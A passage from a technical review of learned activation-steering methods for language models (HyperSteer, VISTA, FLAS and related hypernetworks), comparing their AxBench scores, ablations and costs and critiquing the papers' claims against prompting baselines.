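- The cross-attention variant reads the instruction as text and the prompt through the base model's activations. The base model first processes x up to the steering layer. Then, in each layer of the hypernetwork, every token of the instruction gives a weight to every token of the prompt and takes in the weighted average of their activations.

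When H reads the prompt, Δ differs between prompts but, as in L2S, stays the same for every token of one answer.

The cross-attention modules make each layer of the hypernetwork about 18% larger. To compensate, Sun and colleagues remove the later layers of the copy, keeping 22 of 26 for Gemma-2-2B and 34 of 42 for Gemma-2-9B. The hypernetwork for Gemma-2-2B then has 0.998 times as many parameters as the base model, which is relevant to whether HyperSteer is really a form of fine-tuning. The other two variants keep all the layers.

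### Training through the frozen model

Unlike L2S, HyperSteer has no target vectors to learn from. Its training data are about 16,000 AxBench concepts with 72 prompts each, or roughly 1.15 million examples, and each example comes with an answer y that responds to the prompt and also shows the concept. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote these answers. Training minimises the cross-entropy

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}, Δ)

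where p is the probability that the steered base model gives to the next token of the answer. The loss falls when Δ makes the base model more likely to write what GPT-4o mini wrote.

Each update takes four steps. The hypernetwork produces Δ, the base model runs with Δ added, the loss compares its predictions with the answer, and backpropagation carries the error back through the base model to the hypernetwork. Because the same Δ goes to every token i, the gradient with respect to Δ is a sum over tokens:

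∂L/∂Δ = Σ_i ∂L/∂h′_i.

The chain rule then turns this into a gradient for the hypernetwork's weights φ:

∂L/∂φ = (∂Δ/∂φ)ᵀ ∂L/∂Δ.

The calculation uses the base model's weights but does not change them. On Gemma-2-2B, three passes through the data in batches of 12 take about 288,000 updates.

### Where HyperSteer matches prompting

Sun and colleagues tested HyperSteer on 500 held-in and 500 held-out concepts. The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20. The prompting baseline isn't trained, so its two scores differ only because the concepts do. ReFT-r1 and LoReFT are trained on each concept separately, so they have no held-out score.

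| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | – | 0.777 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, in-context | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

According to its abstract, HyperSteer performs "on par with steering-via-prompting". This is true of the cross-attention variant on held-in concepts, where it beats prompting by 0.011 on the 2B model and 0.016 on the 9B model. On held-out concepts it trails prompting by 0.154 (20%) and 0.157 (14%). Prompting scored slightly higher on the held-out concepts than on the held-in ones, so they are no harder in themselves, and HyperSteer's drop of 0.13 to 0.16 between the two sets comes from not having trained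 on them.

Even HyperSteer's 0.011 lead on held-in concepts is hard to distinguish from zero. Sun and colleagues report no error bars, but Jin and colleagues found a standard error of about 0.010 for their own system's mean score over 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. If Sun and colleagues also followed AxBench's practice of choosing the strength for each concept on the held-out set, they tuned HyperSteer's vectors for new concepts slightly on those same concepts.

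With cross-attention, HyperSteer scores higher on concepts it wasn't trained on than ReFT-r1 does on its own training concepts, by 0.608 to 0.509 on the 2B model and 0.934 to 0.630 on the 9B model. But ReFT-r1 no longer gives the best fixed vectors. On the public AxBench leaderboard kept by Wu and colleagues, vectors trained with RePS, the preference objective, score 0.606 and 0.892 at layer 20 on their own training concepts. HyperSteer on new concepts is therefore level with a well-trained fixed vector on the 2B model and a little ahead on the 9B model. RePS also reached 0.756 at layer 10 of the 2B model, where Sun and colleagues did not test HyperSteer.

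HyperSteer tops the same leaderboard with an average of 0.917, against 0.894 for prompting, but the averages cover different settings. HyperSteer's covers layer 20 of each model, and prompting's covers those two settings plus two in which HyperSteer has no score. On the two shared settings, prompting averages 0.903. The leaderboard uses only HyperSteer's held-in scores.

The comparison with prompting may also be biased, because GPT-4o mini both wrote the training answers and judged the results. HyperSteer learns to imitate GPT-4o mini's style, while a prompted Gemma writes in its own. When Sun and colleagues trained on answers from Gemma-2-2B instead, the steering score fell. They suggest that Gemma's answers may be worse, or that the judge may favour text from its own model. Such a bias would mostly affect the comparison with prompting, because the trained baselines in AxBench also learned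 from GPT-4o mini's answers.

### What reading the prompt adds

On the 2B model, the instruction-only variant scores about the same as ReFT-r1 on held-in concepts (0.512 to 0.509), so a single network can store thousands of fixed vectors that work about as well as separately trained ones. But on held-out concepts it scores 0.373, well below vectors trained for those concepts. On the 9B model, it does better than ReFT-r1 on held-in concepts and matches it on held-out ones.

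Cross-attention raises every score of the instruction-only variant by 0.23 to 0.34. The in-context variant receives the same prompt but raises the scores by only 0.03 to 0.13, so the gain depends on how the hypernetwork reads the prompt. One possible explanation, which Sun and colleagues do not test, is that cross-attention gives the hypernetwork the base model's activations at the layer where Δ will be added, while the in-context variant would have to infer those activations from the text.

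The variants also differ in how they set the steering strength. The instruction-only variant outputs vectors of length 1, and a separate step sets their strength for each concept. When the hypernetwork reads the prompt, it can choose the length of Δ for each prompt. Some of the gain could therefore come from adapting the strength, as with the gated linear edits. The in-context variant can also adapt the strength but gains little from it, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. A direct test would be to average the cross-attention vectors for one concept over many prompts and steer with the average.

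### More concepts, better generalization

Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets of 10 to about 16,000 concepts and tested each version on held-out ones. The score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number n of training concepts:

score ≈ a + b log₁₀ n.

Every tenfold increase in concepts therefore adds about the same amount, b. A network that only memorised its training concepts would not improve this way, because its stored vectors would not help with new instructions.

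The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many concepts HyperSteer would need to match prompting on the 2B model. Going from 10 to 16,000 concepts is 3.2 tenfold increases, and the score at 10 concepts cannot be below zero, so b is at most 0.608/3.2 = 0.19. Closing the 0.154 gap would then take at least 0.8 of a tenfold increase, to about 100,000 concepts. The true number is higher if the score at 10 concepts was above zero, and the line may flatten before then.

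The rise doesn't show that HyperSteer can handle any instruction, because the held-out concepts come from the same pool of automatic labels as the training concepts. The ten that Sun and colleagues list include references to legal terminology, proper nouns, time references and mathematical notation. Labels this general probably resemble some of the 16,000 training concepts, and a larger training set is more likely to contain a close match. The score might rise because the network learns a general way of turning words into vectors, or because it interpolates between training concepts that are closer to the held-out one. Plotting each held-out concept's score against its distance from the nearest training concept would show how far from its training concepts HyperSteer still works.

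Training also gets cheaper per concept as the set grows. Sun and colleagues counted the computation that HyperSteer needs to bring its loss on ten training concepts down to ReFT-r1's average. ReFT-r1 takes about 666 trillion operations for each vector. For HyperSteer with n concepts, the fitted curve is

cost per concept = 88 + 1,521 e^(−0.0034n) trillion operations,

which is about 1,560 for ten concepts and levels off at 88. The two methods break even at about 280 concepts. If the network learned each concept separately, the cost per concept would stay constant, so the fall shows that what it learns for one concept helps with others. The target is a lenient one for the cross-attention variant, though, since a vector that can change with the prompt should reach the loss of a fixed vector more easily.

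### What the ablations suggest about memorising

Sun and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of HyperSteer, training each version on Gemma-2-2B for one pass and testing it on ten concepts:

| Version | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, 2 blocks | 0.707 | 0.549 |
| Cross-attention, 4 blocks | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| Cross-attention, 8 blocks | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| Cross-attention, 20 blocks | 0.733 | 0.623 |
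| Cross-attention, random start | 0.601 | 0.582 |
| Instruction only, trained end to end | 0.517 | 0.340 |
| Instruction only, trained to copy ReFT-r1 vectors | 0.511 | 0.375 |

The test is small, with only ten concepts. Jin and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.22 in scores between concepts, which would give a mean over ten concepts a standard error of about 0.07. Most of the differences in the table are no larger than that, but they are somewhat more reliable than the standard error alone would imply, because all versions were tested on the same concepts.

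Adding depth improves steering more for new concepts than for familiar ones. Going from 2 to 20 blocks raises the score by 0.074 on held-out concepts and 0.026 on held-in ones, and both scores rise with each increase in depth. This fits the idea that a shallow network can recall the vector for an instruction it was trained on, but computing one for an unfamiliar instruction takes more processing.

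Starting HyperSteer from Gemma's weights instead of random ones adds 0.132 on held-in concepts but only 0.041 on held-out ones. (Sun and colleagues report a gain of 0.112, which matches neither figure.) If HyperSteer generalised mainly because pretraining had taught it what English words mean, the pretrained weights should help most on instructions it wasn't trained on. They may instead mainly speed up learning, since one pass through the data is little training for a network that starts from random weights.

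In the last comparison, the hypernetwork learned to reproduce the vectors Δ* that ReFT-r1 had found, with the loss

1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖².

The version trained to copy ReFT-r1's vectors scored about the same as the version trained end-to-end on text. End-to-end training could have found better vectors than ReFT-r1's, but it did not on held-in concepts. Performance there is probably limited more by what one constant vector can do on this model than by how the network learns it. Copying also requires a ReFT-r1 vector for every training concept, and Sun and colleagues chose end-to-end training.

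### Similarity of the vectors, and the limits of the method

Sun and colleagues generated 2,500 cross-attention vectors, 250 for each of ten held-out concepts, and compared their directions by cosine similarity. Vectors for the same concept pointed in similar directions regardless of the prompt. Vectors for different concepts were also somewhat similar, more so than in the instruction-only variant. Sun and colleagues attribute this to common templates and phrasing in the prompts.

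High similarity within a concept means that the prompt changes the direction of Δ only moderately. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it doesn't measure how much the prompt changes the strength. Sun and colleagues found no further structure among the vectors of a single concept, perhaps because the test prompts were too alike. Their plots of the cross-attention weights show that nearly all instruction tokens attend mostly to the same one or few prompt tokens, so the hypernetwork may use only a coarse summary of the prompt.

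Sun and colleagues name several limits. The concepts are narrow and come from automatic labels. HyperSteer edits only the residual stream, and it does so at every token, which may cause side effects that a more selective edit would avoid. Training it takes far more compute than training a single vector, and the method needs access to the model's internals. They also caution that larger models follow written prompts better, so HyperSteer might not compare as well with prompting on those models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) includes HyperSteer in an independent comparison of steering methods.

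The held-out result is also harder to reproduce because, as Jin and colleagues note, no list of the held-out concepts is public. They drew their own 500 at random, so held-out scores from different papers come from different concepts.

### Smaller hypernetworks and other kinds of goal

Three systems from 2026 keep HyperSteer's basic design but take a different input in place of the written instruction. All three use networks much smaller than the models they steer.

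Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, steer image generators. Their hypernetwork is a plain MLP about a thousand times smaller than the generator. It reads an embedding (a vector that summarises meaning) from CLIP, a pretrained network that places images and texts in one shared space. It outputs two vectors, w and b, for each edited layer, and the edit is

h′ = (1 − λ)h + λ(w ⊙ h + b)

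where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and λ sets the strength from 0 to 1. With w equal to 1 everywhere, this is additive steering.

Training pushes the distribution of steered activations towards that of activations from prompts that show the concept. HyperTransport was trained on 610 visual concepts, such as painting styles and colour palettes, and tested on 167 others. On two generators, it showed the new concepts about as strongly as LinEAS, a method that fits the same kind of edit to each concept separately. HyperTransport scored 0.280 on a CLIP-based measure with one generator and 0.266 with the other, against 0.278 and 0.264 for LinEAS. LinEAS took 9 to 16 minutes per concept, and HyperTransport took less than a third of a second.

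HyperSteer's instruction-only variant, the closest counterpart, did not match separately trained vectors on new concepts with the 2B model, although it was trained on 26 times as many concepts. The two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. For example, CLIP already places similar styles close together, and global styles are a narrower set of goals than AxBench's. Maiorca and colleagues compared several encoders and found that versions of CLIP generalised best, so a good embedding of the goal may matter more than the size of the hypernetwork. CLIP also embeds pictures, so a reference image can steer the generator with no further training.

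Writing style is a harder goal to put into words. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the network three abstracts by one scientist, and it predicts a vector for each layer of Qwen3-4B, which then writes an abstract for another of that author's papers. The network trains end to end, as HyperSteer does, and the examples never appear in the base model's prompt. A classifier then tries to recognise the author:

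| Method | Authors seen in training (203) | New authors (328) |
|---|---|---|
| No style information | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| Three abstracts in the prompt | 28.1% | 18.3% |
| Difference-of-means vector | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Predicted vector | 35.0% | 28.4% |
| Predicted LoRA weights | 36.5% | 31.4% |
| Real abstracts | 53.2% | 41.5% |

The predicted vector's gain is 8 abstracts out of 203 for familiar authors and 18 out of 328 for new ones. The gain is at least as large for new authors, which would be good evidence of generalization if the vectors were specific to each author, but Popp and colleagues concede that they did not test whether they are. The network might have learned one shift towards human-written abstracts in general, which would help every author. The classifier also relies partly on topic, so abstracts with no style information score well above chance.

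The predicted vectors also have an average cosine similarity of only −0.03 to −0.05 with the difference-of-means vectors. The two methods still score within half a point of each other on familiar authors, so similarity to a difference-of-means vector is a poor test of whether a predicted vector works.

### VISTA: a vector for each person's values

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) applies the design to a person's values. An encoder compresses the person's survey answers into 32 numbers, and a hypernetwork with 2.4 million parameters turns these into one steering vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. VISTA adds the vector to every token at layer 10. Every vector has length 1, so only the direction differs between people.

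The encoder is part of a small value model that learns to predict a person's remaining answers from those already given. Xu and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train only the hypernetwork, minimizing the cross-entropy between the steered model's choice of answer letter and the person's real answer. The gradients pass through the frozen language model, as in HyperSteer.

The largest test uses 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire. The input is about 130 answers from each respondent, and the test group is 848 respondents not used to train VISTA. A second test uses PrimeX, in which 858 Americans answered questions about their opinions and view of the world. For PrimeX, Xu and colleagues reused the encoder from the World Values Survey test and trained a new hypernetwork.

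| Prediction method | World Values Survey | PrimeX |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | about 73% | about 62% |
| Person's answers in the prompt | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| VISTA, average person's numbers | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| VISTA, another person's numbers | 62.6% | 58.0% |
| VISTA, the person's own numbers | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Value model alone, no language model | 78.9% | 63.2% |

VISTA beats a prompt that contains the same answers by 2.6 points on the World Values Survey and ties with it on PrimeX. On the survey questions that divide people most, the two tie on both datasets. The vector carries information about the individual, since a person's own numbers work better than an average person's or somebody else's. On the World Values Survey, the main direction in which the vectors vary runs towards religious traditionalism. The steered model's positions along this direction for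 new respondents correlate with their real positions at 0.73.

The first row of the table gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer, calculated from Xu and colleagues' finding that respondents differ from the majority on 27% of the World Values Survey test answers and 38% of those in PrimeX. This baseline is about eight points better than the steered model on the World Values Survey and about one point worse on PrimeX. The value model, which has 0.9 million parameters and uses no language model, gets 78.9% on the World Values Survey. Most of the information VISTA has about a respondent on that survey is lost between the 32 numbers and the language model's answer. A single vector of fixed length may be too weak to correct Llama's default answers to so many questions.

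VISTA's strongest advertised results come from a hypernetwork that produces 16 "soft tokens", trained vectors that take the place of words at the start of the prompt, rather than a steering vector. With soft tokens, VISTA beat the prompt by 9.6 points on a synthetic dataset of food preferences, and on PrimeX it was the only system whose free-text answers improved significantly with information about the person. The hypernetwork used for free text had 15 million parameters.

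Xu and colleagues also tried HyperSteer's cross-attention design while choosing their architecture, and it did worse than a hypernetwork that takes only the person's numbers as input. This is the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found, but the evidence is weak, because only two of the 13 trials used cross-attention and the error ranges overlap. One possible reason for the difference is that HyperSteer must fit a concept into answers to all kinds of requests, while VISTA only has to shift a choice between given options. A person's values should shift that choice in much the same direction from one question to the next.

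## FLAS: a learned multi-step map conditioned on a written concept

FLAS (Flow-based Activation Steering) takes a written concept, such as "talk like a pirate", and computes a separate edit for each token of an answer, reaching each edit in three steps. HyperSteer also starts from a written concept, but it adds the same vector to every token, even in the variants that adapt the vector to the prompt. Jin and colleagues released FLAS in May 2026 and present it as the first trained steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, including on concepts absent from its training data. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* lists it as a paper at NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference.

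### How FLAS edits an activation

FLAS works at layer 20 and has two modules. The concept encoder turns each token of the written concept into a vector. It consists of Gemma's token embeddings, first two layers and final normalisation, all frozen. It runs once per concept, and FLAS reuses its output for every token of the answer.

The other module, the FlowBlock, is the velocity field. It resembles a single transformer layer with one extra part, and it is the only module that training changes. It takes an activation h, a time t and the encoded concept c, and processes them in this order:

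- It converts t into 128 sine and cosine values. A small MLP turns these into a vector, which the block adds to h.
- In cross-attention, the activation takes in a weighted average of the concept's vectors.
- In self-attention, the activation takes in information from the activations of earlier tokens, but not later ones.
- An MLP transforms the result.

The velocity v(h, t, c) is the block's output minus its input. In FLAS, each token of the prompt and the answer receives information from the concept through cross-attention, so each can get its own shift. HyperSteer's cross-attention runs in the opposite direction, passing information from the prompt to the instruction.

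FLAS then takes N Euler steps over a total flow time T:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) v(h_k, kT/N, c), for k = 0, …, N − 1

where h₀ is the original activation and N is 3 by default. With T = 2, the block runs at times 0, 2/3 and 4/3, and each step adds two-thirds of the velocity. The later layers of the base model receive only the end point h₃. They never receive h₁ or h₂.

Suppose the velocity is the same vector u at every point and every time. The three steps then add up to

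h₃ = h + (T/3)u + (T/3)u + (T/3)u = h + Tu,

which is additive steering with strength T. If u changes with the concept and with nothing else, the result is HyperSteer's instruction-only variant. With N = 1 the edit is h + T v(h, 0, c), a single shift that can still differ from token to token.

The FlowBlock uses the same weights at each step, so three steps amount to a three-layer network with shared weights. The block has 97.6 million trainable parameters for Gemma-2-2B and 255 million for Gemma-2-9B.

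### Training without a flow-matching target

FLAS borrows the velocity field and the Euler steps of flow matching, but not its training objective. *UniSteer*, a true flow-matching system, trains its network to predict velocities towards activations recorded from the base model. FLAS has no such end points and learns as HyperSteer does, from GPT-4o mini's written answers:

L = L_next + 0.1 L_div

L_next is the same cross-entropy loss on next-word predictions that HyperSteer uses. FLAS also backpropagates it through the three steps to the block's weights.

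A flow-matching network has a target distribution, so its end points should resemble activations that the base model produces itself. The drawback of this choice is that FLAS's end points may not. Its objective only requires that the remaining layers turn the end point into the right words, and it sets no targets for the points along the way.

The second term, L_div, discourages similar velocities for different concepts. For each example in a batch, FLAS averages the velocity of the last step over all tokens. The term penalises high cosine similarity between the averages of examples with different concepts. Jin and colleagues added it because, early in training, next-word prediction gives only a weak signal for telling concepts apart, and the velocity field can collapse to one direction for all of them. Without the penalty, the held-out score falls from 1.015 to 0.932.

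FLAS trains on the roughly 16,000 AxBench concepts, except for 500 that Jin and colleagues set aside. Training lasts at most 80,000 updates of 32 examples each, or about 2.6 million examples in total. HyperSteer used about 3.5 million over three passes.

### Flow time as a strength dial

For each training example, FLAS draws T at random between 0.5 and 2. A user can then vary T to make the concept weaker or stronger without further training.

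It isn't obvious why this works. The written answer is the same for every T, so nothing in the data links a larger T to a stronger expression of the concept, and a network that could infer T would do best to cancel its effect. The FlowBlock receives the current time t but not T. At the first step t is always 0, so the first shift, (T/3) v(h, 0, c), is exactly proportional to T. At later steps t depends on T, so the block could use it to compensate, but the scores suggest that it does so only in part.

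*Beyond Steering Vectors* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the project page for FLAS, reports that performance stays stable for T from 0.5 to 4. On the 9B model, the judge's concept score rises steadily with T, while the scores for instruction following and fluency stay near those of the unsteered model. ReFT-r1, DiffMean and a linear transport method each collapse on at least one score as their strength increases. The upper half of FLAS's range is extrapolation. At T = 4, the last step runs at time 8/3, twice the latest time the block was trained on.

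Strong steering reduces fluency more on the 2B model. At T = 4, the concept score for held-out concepts reaches 1.33 out of 2, but the fluency score drops to about 0.85. Without the L_div penalty, the concept score levels off near 1.05 at about T = 1.5 and then declines, and fluency falls to about 0.2 at T = 4. The penalty thus helps most at strengths beyond the training range.

### Scores on familiar and new concepts

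Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on 100 held-in and 100 held-out concepts, with ten prompts each and T fixed at 2. The scores for prompting and HyperSteer come from earlier papers.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

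On new concepts, FLAS's score drops by only 0.010 for the 2B model and 0.072 for the 9B model, less than half of HyperSteer's drop for each. As in HyperSteer's test, though, the new concepts are of the same kind as the training concepts.

FLAS needs a large training set to generalise. Jin and colleagues also trained it on nine, 500, 1,862 and 5,458 concepts. With nine, most held-out scores are close to zero. FLAS overtakes the prompting score of 0.762 somewhere between 1,862 and 5,458 concepts, whereas HyperSteer scored well below it even with the full set.

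Smaller training sets also produce more uneven results. The standard deviation of the score across held-out concepts is 0.39 after training on 1,862 concepts, 0.31 after 5,458 and 0.24 after the full set. Some new concepts apparently work well even with a small training set, while others fail until it is larger. That would happen if FLAS interpolates between training concepts, as HyperSteer may, and needs a similar training concept for each new one.

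Jin and colleagues ran one rival method themselves, Linear-AcT, which fits a separate linear map for each entry of the activation and each concept. It scored 0.144 on the 2B model and 0.270 on the 9B model at layer 20, even with a choice of 11 strengths per concept. When they applied it at every layer, the score rose to 0.187 on the 2B model and fell to 0.161 on the 9B model. These results are close to DiffMean's and provide little evidence about FLAS's lead over stronger methods.

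### Does FLAS beat prompting?

On held-out concepts, FLAS scores 0.253 higher than prompting on the 2B model and 0.022 higher on the 9B model. Both differences are between FLAS's average over its own 100 concepts and an average that Sun and colleagues published for prompting on a different set of 500.

The choice of concepts alone changes the score by about as much as the smaller lead. Jin and colleagues scored FLAS on the 2B model with all 500 held-out concepts and got an average of 1.003, slightly below the published 1.015. When they repeatedly drew 100 of those concepts at random, 95% of the draws scored within 0.038 of that average. Five particular draws scored between 0.994 and 1.023.

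For a comparison between two separate sets of concepts, the relevant number is the standard error of the difference. FLAS's score over 100 concepts has a standard error of 0.024 on the 2B model. If prompting's scores vary about as much between concepts, its average over 500 has a standard error of about 0.010, and the difference has one of

√(0.024² + 0.010²) = 0.026.

The lead on the 2B model is about ten standard errors, too large to be explained by an unlucky choice of concepts. If the spread is similar on the 9B model, the held-out lead there is less than one standard error, and the data are equally compatible with a tie. The held-in lead on that model, 0.110, is about four standard errors. "Consistently" is therefore too strong for new concepts on the larger model, the setting that matters most. Running the prompting baseline on the same 500 held-out concepts would probably have shown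 whether the lead there is real, because a paired comparison removes most of the variation between concepts.

The choice of final weights may also have helped FLAS a little. Jin and colleagues kept the weights with the lowest validation loss. The training command for this dataset, published on the project's GitHub account, flas-ai, holds out 500 concepts for checks during training. The test concepts probably come from the same 500, in which case they influenced the choice of weights. The benefit should be small, since the checks measured next-word loss and not the judge's scores.

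The choice of strength probably did not raise FLAS's scores. flas-ai's instructions follow AxBench's rule of choosing the best strength for each concept on half of the prompts, but Jin and colleagues state that all their FLAS scores use T = 2 for every concept. flas-ai also used T = 2 when it later rescored the weights at half precision, and the result fell within the published confidence interval.

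A more serious doubt about the score is that AxBench does not check whether answers are true, so an answer can gain points by making things up. Jin and colleagues show six comparisons on the 2B model in which FLAS scores 1.2 or 1.5 and both the unsteered and the prompted model score 0. In one, the concept is "numerical references or identifiers" and a user asks why stars are invisible from the city. The FLAS answer cites a US government agency for the claim that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the sky, and mentions $1,200 in damages. With the same concept, the steered model answers a question about Nietzsche's influence by inventing a "High-Impact-Recall-Source" framework and a rating of "A10B5". The judge gave both answers full marks for instruction following.

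The prompted answers in these examples often try to comply but get no credit. For the concept "numbers and their related formatting in data representation", the prompted model compares care of a wooden table to the way "a number's precise digits" enhance its meaning, and the judge marks the concept as absent. Six selected examples don't show how often this happens, and prompting's average of 0.762 means that it often does better. But the result does depend on what GPT-4o mini counts as real use of a concept rather than a token mention. As with HyperSteer's scores, the judge may also prefer its own style, which would favour FLAS over a prompted Gemma.

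FLAS's lead over prompting is also likely to shrink on larger models. From the 2B to the 9B model, prompting's held-out score rises by 0.329 and FLAS's by 0.098. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but Sun and colleagues warned of the same effect for HyperSteer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* retrained FLAS and found that no steering method on either model expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without larger side effects.

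### What the extra steps contribute

Jin and colleagues trained 19 versions of FLAS on the 2B model, mostly with one change each, and compared them on the same 100 held-out concepts at T = 2. The most informative results are:

| Version | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| Default: one block, three steps | 1.015 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Edit at layer 15 instead of 20 | 0.946 |
| No penalty on similar concepts | 0.932 |
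| No cross-attention to the concept | 0.109 |

The last row is a sanity check that removes cross-attention, so the block has no information about the concept. The score drops sharply. A general change of style that the judge likes could therefore contribute to FLAS's high scores, but it can't explain them alone.

The gains from two and three steps are statistically significant on paired tests. Using more than three steps brings no significant improvement, nor does adding a second or third block to the velocity field. The tests account for variation between concepts but not between training runs. Each version appears to come from a single run, so the 0.045 gap between two and three steps is less certain than its p-value suggests.

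One-step FLAS scores 0.229 more than HyperSteer, which is over half of the full system's lead of 0.407. The split is approximate because HyperSteer's score comes from other concepts. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't come from following a path over several steps. It could come from giving each token its own shift, from reading the current activation, from the penalty, or from other differences in training. No version of FLAS gives all tokens the same shift, so the value of separate shifts wasn't measured.

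The remaining 0.178, from one step to three, may not be due to the flow either. Three steps run the block three times, which makes the computation three layers deep, and a deeper network usually fits a function better whether or not its layers are treated as steps along a path. A one-step version with three stacked blocks would separate the two explanations, but it isn't among the 19 runs. The finding that extra blocks don't help doesn't settle the question, because those versions seem to have kept the three steps and so were already deep enough.

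The one-step version may be at a further disadvantage because its flow time t is always 0, which gives the block no information about T. It has to produce one shift that works when multiplied by anything from 0.5 to 2, while the three-step block can adjust its later steps. The comparison also covers only T = 2, and the one-step version might score better at another strength.

### Do the curved paths describe activation space?

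Jin and colleagues also examined the paths that activations follow. They steered with 60 concepts on ten prompts each, using a ten-step version to get more points on each path. At each step they averaged the activation over 40 generated tokens and plotted its displacement from the start along a few main directions.

For every concept, the paths start in a shared direction, turn sharply, and continue into a region specific to that concept. A second analysis compared the velocities at the ten steps. For T = 2 and T = 3, the late steps point in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.7, while the similarity between early and late steps is below 0.25. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering "requires curved, multi-step, token-varying interventions" and suggest that earlier assumptions about the geometry of activation space may be incomplete.

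The problem with this inference is that the base model receives only the end of the path. Suppose an activation starts at (0, 0) and three steps add (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 3). The path goes right, then up, and ends at (3, 6). Adding the vector (3, 6) in one step gives the same activation, so the later layers produce the same text. Every bent path has a straight path with the same end, and the next-word loss is the same for both.

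The shape of the path therefore depends on the FlowBlock and the rest of the objective. A network of several layers normally writes different things at different layers, and this isn't treated as evidence that its input space is curved. The penalty L_div also acts only on the last step, pushing the final velocities of different concepts apart while letting the early ones be similar. This favours the pattern in the plots, where the velocities for different concepts start alike and differ by the end. The plots come from versions trained with the penalty, so they can't show how much of the pattern it causes.

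The shared start may also come from the training data. GPT-4o mini wrote all the training answers, so one shift towards its style would lower the loss for every concept. The printed examples are consistent with this, since several of the FLAS answers are plain paragraphs where unsteered Gemma uses headings and bullet points. Steering with the shared component alone would show whether it changes anything besides style.

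KANSteer gives better evidence for curvature, because Butt and colleagues fitted its curve through activations that an image generator itself produced. FLAS's intermediate points may be activations that the base model never produces. Jin and colleagues could test this by passing those points to the later layers and checking whether the text expresses the concept more strongly from one point to the next.

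The end points are more relevant, since the later layers do process them. Here the results look rather linear. According to Jin and colleagues, once the path has turned, T controls how far the activation travels along the concept's own direction. Over the strengths they plot, from T = 1.5 to 3, the end point then moves roughly as

h′(T) ≈ h + a + (T − 1.5)d

where a is the displacement at T = 1.5 and d is a direction for the concept. This is additive steering from a shifted starting point. The formula describes averages over tokens seen along a few directions, so single tokens may behave differently.

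The differences between tokens are harder to dismiss because they do reach the base model. Jin and colleagues compared the total displacements of different tokens in the three-step version, using 100 pairs of a held-out concept and a prompt. The mean cosine similarity was 0.294, with a standard deviation of 0.133, whereas additive steering would give 1. Displacements were more alike within the prompt and within the answer than between the two, and more alike for nearby tokens than for distant ones.

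To see what 0.294 means, write each displacement as a common vector m plus a remainder r that is peculiar to the token. If the remainders are at right angles to m and to each other, and of equal length, the similarity between two tokens is

|m|² / (|m|² + |r|²).

A value of 0.294 means that about 29% of the squared length is common to all tokens and 71% is specific to each. FLAS clearly moves different tokens differently, but good steering may not require this. The objective doesn't penalise movement that has no effect on the later layers' output, so some of the 71% may not change the text. Replacing every displacement with the average over tokens and scoring the result would show how much the token-specific part matters.

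### Cost, and the move to other models

FLAS slows down the whole answer because it computes a new edit for each token, while HyperSteer does all its steering computation before the first word. Jin and colleagues timed both on one GPU, and the last column below is calculated from their timings.

| Model and method | Processing the prompt | Each generated token | Answer of 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
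| 2B, no steering | 35 ms | 34 ms | 4.4 s |
| 2B, HyperSteer | 124 ms | 35 ms | 4.6 s |
| 2B, FLAS | 55 ms | 52 ms | 6.7 s |
| 9B, no steering | 57 ms | 57 ms | 7.4 s |
| 9B, HyperSteer | 182 ms | 58 ms | 7.6 s |
| 9B, FLAS | 94 ms | 80 ms | 10.3 s |

FLAS is faster than HyperSteer only for answers of up to about four tokens. For longer ones, it adds 52% to the time per token on the 2B model and 39% on the 9B model. Much of this overhead seems avoidable, because the FlowBlock is about the size of one transformer layer, and running it three times in a 26-layer model should add about 12% to the computation. Jin and colleagues say they have not optimised the code, and expect to reduce the overhead to 25–30% on the 2B model and 18–22% on the 9B model.

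FLAS needs much less memory than HyperSteer, whose hypernetwork is about as large as the base model. By flas-ai's figures, FLAS raises the memory needed to run Gemma-2-2B only from 4.9 to about 5.1 GB, because its concept encoder shares weights with the base model. Prompting adds nothing to the time per generated token, but the AxBench version calls GPT-4o mini once per new concept to write the prompt.

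Each FlowBlock works with only one base model. To test whether the method carries over to other models, Jin and colleagues trained a 134-million-parameter block for Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, using the AxBench data made for Gemma. It scored 0.960 on the 100 held-out concepts. They compare this with the 0.762 that prompting scored on Gemma-2-2B, but they did not run the right comparison, which is prompting on Qwen3-4B. Prompting scores 1.091 on the 9B Gemma, so it may well score above 0.762 on a model more capable than Gemma-2-2B. The result shows that the training recipe also works outside Gemma, but leaves open whether it beats prompting on Qwen3-4B.

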